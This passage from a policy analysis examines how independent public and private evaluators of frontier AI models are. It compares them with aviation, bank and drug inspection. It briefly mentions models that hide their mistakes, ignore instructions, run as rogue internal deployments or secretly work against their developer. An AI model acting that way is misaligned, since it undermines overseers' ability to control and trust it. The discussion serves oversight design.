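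The UK institute has also had to adapt to its government's priorities. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it on security and crime. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, although the minister insisted that its work wouldn't change. Concentrating on severe dangers is reasonable for a small body, but a public evaluator that dislikes such a change has to accept it because it can't look for another funder as a private one could.

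Ministers can also push for more openness. On December 1, 2026, the government announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on AI's growing risks (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). His request was welcome, but it was made at his discretion. A law could instead require the institute to publish its main findings within a fixed time unless it gave a security reason for withholding them.

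#### Growth, procurement and partnerships

Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they buy the companies' products. The British announcement that refocused the institute on security also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to grow the economy. No public evidence shows that the agreement affected the institute's tests, but a minister who wants a company to invest has a reason to prefer that bad news about it come out later or in milder language. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict, although the British evaluators, unlike Accenture, don't share in the revenue.

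The US Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth. For this reason, Transformer reports, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or State. The centre also helps the agency that runs much of the government's purchasing to evaluate AI products. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate, since a test might help them win contracts. It could also put pressure on testers if the government had already committed to a product.

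#### National rivalry

The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and NIST published the results. If it published findings on Chinese models but kept those on American models private, readers would get a distorted picture even if every test was fair. National rivalry could explain such a pattern, but so could a difference in access, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and the centre can test them without an agreement with the company.

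Rivalry between allies can also limit which models a government body gets to test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request. The White House wanted time to secure American systems against the models' abilities. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, explaining that only American organizations had access to it.

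The interruption seems to have been short. On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the testing as having resumed after an American block, though ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about the new arrangements but acknowledged that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

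The earlier condition for softening a finding doesn't cover this risk well, because the institute could lose access without having upset any developer. The institute would also have a reason to avoid upsetting the White House, because if it found that an American safety policy had failed, it might lose access to every American developer at once.

### Hiring private evaluators with public money

A public body could use a private evaluator for some of its testing. The public body would choose the question, select and pay the evaluator, and obtain access to the model for it. The evaluator would run the tests and report to the public body and the developer at the same time. This would remove the developer's power to choose its evaluator. None of the American laws and bills on private audits does that.

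*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to divide the work of designing tests. A public body can design them itself, which keeps information secure but costs a lot and does little to help new evaluators grow. It can design them jointly with contractors, which brings in specialists but requires more coordination. It can give grants to outside groups, which encourages experiments and repeat studies but makes quality harder to control. Or it can leave the work to developers, who have the most expertise and the clearest conflict of interest.

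Thurnherr and colleagues suggest choosing among these options according to the danger and the method. Tests that need classified information should stay close to government. If a danger is urgent and no good test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it. Publicly accountable bodies should play a larger part when preventing the harm matters a great deal and both developers and private evaluators have other incentives. The suggestions are mainly about who designs tests, but Thurnherr and colleagues note that designing, running and interpreting a test often overlap.

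The UK institute already uses the joint approach. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, to build the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security. SpecterOps contributed its skills without needing a relationship with OpenAI. If its work made OpenAI look bad, the institute had to deal with OpenAI's reaction.

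That protection is only partial if the evaluator also works with developers directly. In the earlier example, a relationship with a developer was worth 10, and an adverse finding put half of that at risk. Suppose a public body takes over the fees and the access needed for required tests, leaving other dealings worth 4, such as research projects and free model time. An adverse finding then puts 2 at risk, less than the expected loss of 3 from being caught softening a finding.

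But the evaluator now has a relationship with the government to protect. If that relationship is worth 6, and a finding that embarrasses ministers adds a 20% chance of losing it, the expected loss grows by 1.2. The total of 3.2 is slightly more than 3, so the evaluator is tempted again. A contract that guaranteed half of the government work for several years would cut the total to 2.6. Several public buyers would also help, because an evaluator that upset one government could still work for another. METR already receives money from both the UK institute and the AI Office, though not under this kind of arrangement.

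Access is the main obstacle to having governments choose evaluators. The UK and US bodies can ask a developer to admit an evaluator they have chosen, but they can't require it to. A developer that trusts government testers with its secrets might refuse a private organization that also works for a rival. Of existing laws, Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a full system of government-appointed evaluators, because it lets the Commission appoint experts and demand access. The EU would still need to decide how to pay the experts and whether they could publish their findings.

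The public body also needs enough expertise to recognize poor work. If it hired a private evaluator because nobody on its staff understood scheming, it would struggle to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, and it might keep choosing the same well-known organization. Employing a few specialists to repeat a sample of the tests would make commissioning much safer and would cost far less than employing a full staff of evaluators.

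### Gottheimer's proposal for mandatory review

US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to test the most powerful models itself. He and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans.

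The NSA would have 30 days to look for model abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and it could take another 30 days if necessary. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing its model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

This would go much further than the executive order President Trump signed on June 2. The order called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

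Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't substitute for national security oversight. He thinks outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about capacity, because the specialist evaluators employ so few people. A legal duty would also prevent a developer from withholding a model, allowing too few days for testing or dropping an evaluator after a harsh report. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not "about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

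Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on tests for biological risk needs no classified information. For example, an evaluator can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. This weakens the argument about clearances, which matter more for tests that involve known weapons or secret weaknesses in government systems. The NSA could run those tests while others did the rest.

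#### Deadlines and queues

The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but with too few reviewers, it would also let models go ahead before their reviews are finished. Suppose developers submit 40 models and major updates a year, and the NSA has three teams that each review one model at a time. The teams can complete about 36 reviews a year if each takes 30 days, but only about 18 if each takes the full 60, in which case more than half of the submissions could go ahead without a finished review. Seven teams would be enough if submissions arrived evenly, but rivals sometimes release models within days of each other.

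A developer could also make a review harder to finish by supplying records late. Starting the 30 days only when the NSA has everything it needs would prevent this, as long as the agency couldn't keep asking for more documents to delay the start.

Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, worries instead that a shortage of AI reviewers will hold up developers. It imagines a town where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months and nobody explains a rejection. A small laboratory might run out of money during a wait that a large company could survive. Most of this criticism concerns the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, and the deadlines in Gottheimer's bill address part of it. But the newsletter's demand for written reasons applies to his bill too. If the NSA recommended a change without explaining why, neither the developer nor anyone else could tell whether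 the agency had made a mistake.

#### Secrecy and political pressure

An NSA review might tell the public very little. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might see a model's hacking ability as a tool to keep rather than a danger to fix.

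A compulsory review would also give the administration more power over companies it dislikes. Officials have already removed a director over his past at Anthropic and blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreigners. They may have had good reasons, but outsiders had little evidence to judge those decisions. Under Gottheimer's bill, a government could hold up one developer's model for 60 days while clearing a rival's in 30. Publishing the length of each review and an unclassified summary of the findings would make favouritism easier to notice.

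The reported scope leaves out some of the dangers that worry evaluators most. Reviews would happen before release, so a developer could use a model internally for months without a review. METR's warning about rogue deployments concerned agents working inside the companies. The NSA might also clear a model that hides its mistakes or ignores instructions, if it judged that the model couldn't seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. Those problems would still require embedded evaluators, whose access would still depend on the developer.

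## Public inspectors and dominant firms in aviation, banking and medicines

Governments began testing frontier AI models in 2023, but they have inspected aircraft, banks and medicines for generations. Public inspectors in these industries have legal powers that most AI testers lack, and companies usually can't replace them with more lenient ones. The inspectors have still missed serious dangers and sometimes failed to act on those they noticed.

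### A comparison of nine inspection systems

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection systems, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do the inspecting themselves. The systems include airliner certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants and audits of company accounts. The paper scores each system for "criticality", which combines the harm outsiders could suffer, the uncertainty of the risk, the difficulty of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. It also measures how concentrated each industry is.

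Public bodies did more of the inspection work where an industry was critical and dominated by a few firms. In aviation, officials help design the inspection, collect the evidence and judge it. Private organizations test most radio devices, because there are too many for the government to test and a faulty one does relatively little harm. The government mainly checks those organizations.

Frontier AI would probably count as a concentrated market. The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, and treats nuclear energy's score of 1,500 as high. Five AI developers with equal shares would score 2,000 (5 × 20²). Stein and colleagues argue that a public body could handle the audits even if it worked slowly, because a market with few companies needs few audits.

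Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could run standard benchmarks and review a developer's governance and security under public supervision. By scaling staff numbers in other industries to AI's revenue, Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors, though they call this estimate rough.

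Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine systems works. They assume that a system works better when it suits its industry, so the pattern they found in governments' choices does not show what governments should choose. Concentration can also make public inspection harder. An agency that inspects one giant company has fewer files to read, but that company may have far more political influence than any firm in a crowded industry.

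Aviation ranks near the top for government involvement, but manufacturers' employees do much of the US government's certification work. A ranking based on officials' formal roles can therefore overstate how much checking officials do themselves.

### Boeing employees who certify for the government

Before passengers can fly on a new type of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design, the factory's production process and each finished aircraft. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress has encouraged the agency to delegate certification to manufacturers' employees and consultants. Boeing has a unit of its own employees who do this work. Boeing pays them, but they represent the FAA when they check whether a design meets the agency's rules.

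This gives the government access to expertise it would struggle to hire, but an engineer may have to tell the government something that delays their employer's product.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about some of the problems years earlier.

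In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 another representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor.

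In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee's staff acknowledge that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules. A rule against lying wouldn't have been enough, because some of the most important information was never requested.

FAA officials made mistakes too. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety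 concerns would not be addressed.

A report by one party's staff may judge an agency more harshly than a neutral investigator would. But the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson told Congress that the certification system was not broken but could improve, Good Morning America reported.

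As a public agency, the FAA had legal access to the 737 MAX's design and the power to ground the aircraft, and Boeing could not switch to another American certifier. But the FAA still depended on Boeing for much of its information and expertise, and FAA managers could weaken their own engineers' findings. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, three days after the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

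#### What changed after the crashes

Some members of Congress wanted to abolish delegation, according to Flying's *Briefing* (2021). In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept it but gave the FAA more control. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and appoint safety advisers to communicate with these employees. The law also bans manufacturers from interfering with their work or unduly pressuring them. Congress deleted an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions, according to the notes to *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*.

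The new powers did not immediately bring enough expertise. In February 2021 the inspector general still found weak oversight of Boeing's representatives and limited engineering resources at the FAA, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). An expert panel required by the new law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

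In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. A production limit is a useful penalty for a company that the country can't easily replace. It cost Boeing money but let it stay in business, whereas closing Boeing would have left the United States without a maker of large airliners.

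In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can compare the two sets of results, but Boeing's staff know which weeks are theirs and may be more careful than they would be without the comparison.

### Examiners inside the banks

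Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency station examiners at the largest banks all year. A bank can't refuse to admit them. The examiners can question staff, read internal records and give the bank a confidential rating. Their agencies can order changes or restrict the bank's business.

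The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2008) says the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed some risk specialists with its teams at individual banks but had them report to a separate risk department. They could speak directly to a bank's employees without answering to the head of the team that dealt with that bank every day. An AI evaluator could organise embedded staff in the same way.

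This structure did not make the New York Fed assertive enough. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. He interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that he concluded the New York Fed had become too cautious and deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened the examiners' findings to reach an institutional consensus.

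Some examiners had offices inside the banks but still did not act on what they saw, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). They told Beim it was demoralising when banks complained about them and senior managers gave them too little support. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* adds that resident examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped.

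Workload was another problem. The New York Fed managed the financial crisis by postponing important parts of its supervision of individual banks, according to an internal review that the Federal Reserve (2010) gave to the commission investigating the crisis. A public AI tester could face the same choice after a major incident, when ministers want urgent advice and the next models still need testing.

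Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said that her managers had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her over the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit, so the case doesn't establish why she lost her job. It still shows that an examiner can be at risk from her own employer even when the bank can't dismiss her.

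The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 provides more recent evidence. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank, so the problem was not unique to New York.

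Despite these failures, there is evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of their size rank within a district. Those that received more attention made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. Some of the researchers worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in this result, but the comparison is better evidence of supervision's average effect than a list of failed banks.

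#### Rotation and jobs at banks

Alternating examiners provide better evidence on rotation than the history of any one agency. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this schedule to compare how the two rated the same banks. Federal regulators downgraded banks almost twice as often as state regulators. A bank examined only by its state regulator would therefore probably have received more favourable ratings.

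The difference seemed to come mostly from the weight state regulators gave to the local economy, and partly from their resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. The result suggests that two public testers with different loyalties could check each other even if there were too few testers to assign by lottery. For example, a British and an American body might take turns testing the same developer, although both governments might want its investment.

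Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks wanted people who understood demanding rules, rather than that they were rewarding lenient regulators with jobs. But the study followed overall movements between jobs, so some individuals may still have softened their findings to please a future employer.

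US law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving government. A similar rule for public AI testers would not stop them from deferring to developers because they want a pleasant working relationship. Bloomberg reports that regulators under the Trump administration dropped a plan to keep examiners from growing too close to banks.

#### When banks could choose their regulator

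Public inspectors sometimes compete for clients too. American banks can sometimes change their regulator by changing the type of licence they hold. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being lenient. The agency relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. The largest of these, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue and failed in 2008. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

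Washington Mutual's share would have stayed at or below the accountants' 15% threshold, so their rule would not have flagged the relationship. The agency also had reason to fear losing other institutions to its rivals. A government AI tester could face similar pressure if developers could choose which country's body tested a model first, or use one government's test to meet another's requirement.

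Large banks can't refuse examination, and their regulators can impose changes, so examiners don't need a bank's goodwill to keep their access. But the examiners' public status did not make their managers support them or protect supervision from political pressure, and it kept their findings secret. METR can publish what it learns at Anthropic, with some redactions, whereas a bank examiner usually can't tell the public that a manager ignored a warning. This makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether bank examiners use their powers, which are much greater than METR's.

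### Fees and deadlines for new medicines

The manufacturer of a new medicine pays for the trials and has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA can keep it off the market without proving that it is dangerous. FDA reviewers examine the underlying data, repeat many of the analyses and can inspect factories and trial sites. Stein and colleagues report that more than 70% of the people on FDA auditing teams are technical specialists.

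New drugs often used to wait more than two years for an FDA decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge manufacturers fees to hire more reviewers, and in exchange the agency accepted goals for how quickly it would finish reviews. It now usually aims to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For most new drugs, these periods start after an initial 60-day check.

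In fiscal 2025 a drug application that included clinical data cost about $4.3 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. The agency collects well over $1 billion a year in prescription drug user fees, so one application supplies less than half a percent of them. No company can threaten the agency's budget by withdrawing a product. If five AI developers paid equal shares into a pool, each would supply 20% of its fees.

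The drug industry has more influence as a group. Industry fees pay for around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines, and Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years. The FDA negotiates the terms, including review deadlines, with industry before each renewal. If Congress let the programme lapse, the agency could lose many of its reviewers. Manufacturers disagree about individual drugs but share an interest in faster reviews.

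#### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the manufacturer and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

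The estimated odds ratio for withdrawal was 5.5, but it was very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval was 1.3 to 27.8. If, for example, manufacturers withdrew 2% of drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply that they withdrew about 10% of drugs approved near a deadline. The interval would allow from under 3% to about 36%.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that correcting them removed the statistically significant association. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data but maintained that approvals close to the deadline carried more risk. Another possible explanation is that reviewers may take longer over drugs with worrying evidence, so the drugs approved near a deadline might have been riskier even if nobody had rushed.

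Later studies have mostly supported the association. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems, and found signs that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues studied 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. The difference is smaller than in the 2008 study, but a separate group of researchers found it, and they counted more kinds of problem. The 2017 study still can't fully separate the effect of haste from the effect of difficult cases taking until the deadline.

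Even if deadlines cause some mistakes, abolishing them could do more harm. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that manufacturers later withdrew. Delaying an AI model can also postpone its benefits. But a dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a drug mainly harms the people who take it.

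An FDA deadline is safer than the one in Gottheimer's bill because a drug isn't approved just because the agency runs out of time. Reviewers can also meet the deadline by telling the manufacturer that its evidence isn't good enough. A deadline for AI reviews could keep pressure on the agency without letting unreviewed models through if missing it triggered an explanation to Congress, more reviewers or a refund.

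#### Disagreement on the record

The FDA does not depend on any one company's fees, but it has still formed close relationships with companies it regulates. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had found the main evidence convincing and its statistical reviewer had objected. A congressional investigation later criticised the unusually close collaboration between agency staff and Biogen.

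Politicians can also intervene. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge later called her decision politically motivated.

Public status gives the FDA detailed data, control over market entry and freedom from competition with other American drug reviewers. The fees also gave it more experts, but it has to renegotiate the fee terms with industry. Companies and politicians can still influence the FDA, but outsiders have a better chance of seeing this than they do with bank supervisors, because the FDA publishes its staff's scientific reviews after approving a new drug, including many disagreements. Outsiders could see that Aduhelm's approval went against the statistician's advice, whereas Beim's account of watered-down findings at the New York Fed stayed secret for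 more than a year.

### What AI testers could copy

Compulsory access would carry over to AI most directly, because an inspector's legal right to enter doesn't depend on how many other inspectors exist. Among the main AI testing bodies, only the EU AI Office has such a right. Access rules should also require developers to volunteer important information. Otherwise, a developer could answer every question truthfully and still leave out a test that officials didn't know about, as happened at Boeing.

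A government could also copy the ban on interfering with employees who represent the FAA. It could designate some of a developer's safety staff to report directly to a public tester and make it illegal to punish them for doing so. This would protect employees more clearly than a promise from the company. But the 2024 findings about pay at Boeing suggest that a ban alone is too weak. The public tester might also have to approve any dismissal or pay cut while an employee held the role and for a year or two afterwards.

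As the FAA did with its production limit, a regulator could restrict an AI developer without imposing a complete ban. It could cap how many customers may use a model, switch off one dangerous ability or limit how many agents the developer runs internally. Officials would probably use such powers more readily than a ban, especially against a company that government departments and hospitals depended on. They would have to check compliance, which is harder for agents on private servers than for aircraft leaving a factory.

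The burden of proof used for medicines is harder to apply to AI. A drug company can show that patients who took a medicine did better than patients who did not, but there is no agreed equivalent trial for whether a model will secretly work against its developer. A government could still require developers to hand over raw test results, and could repeat the most important analyses itself. It would have to keep hiring specialists to do this as methods changed.

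Regulators in these industries also have time to correct a mistake when problems appear, because an airliner's design certificate normally lasts indefinitely and doctors may prescribe a drug for decades. But by the time a public tester understands why it missed a danger in one AI model, the developer may be running several newer ones inside the company.

Foreign regulators provided a check in aviation that AI testing could reproduce. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX without needing the FAA's permission. They had largely relied on American certification before the crashes, but European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it return. To do the same for AI, several governments would need their own access to the models and enough staff to reach separate conclusions. If British and European testers relied on an American report, all three could miss the same danger.
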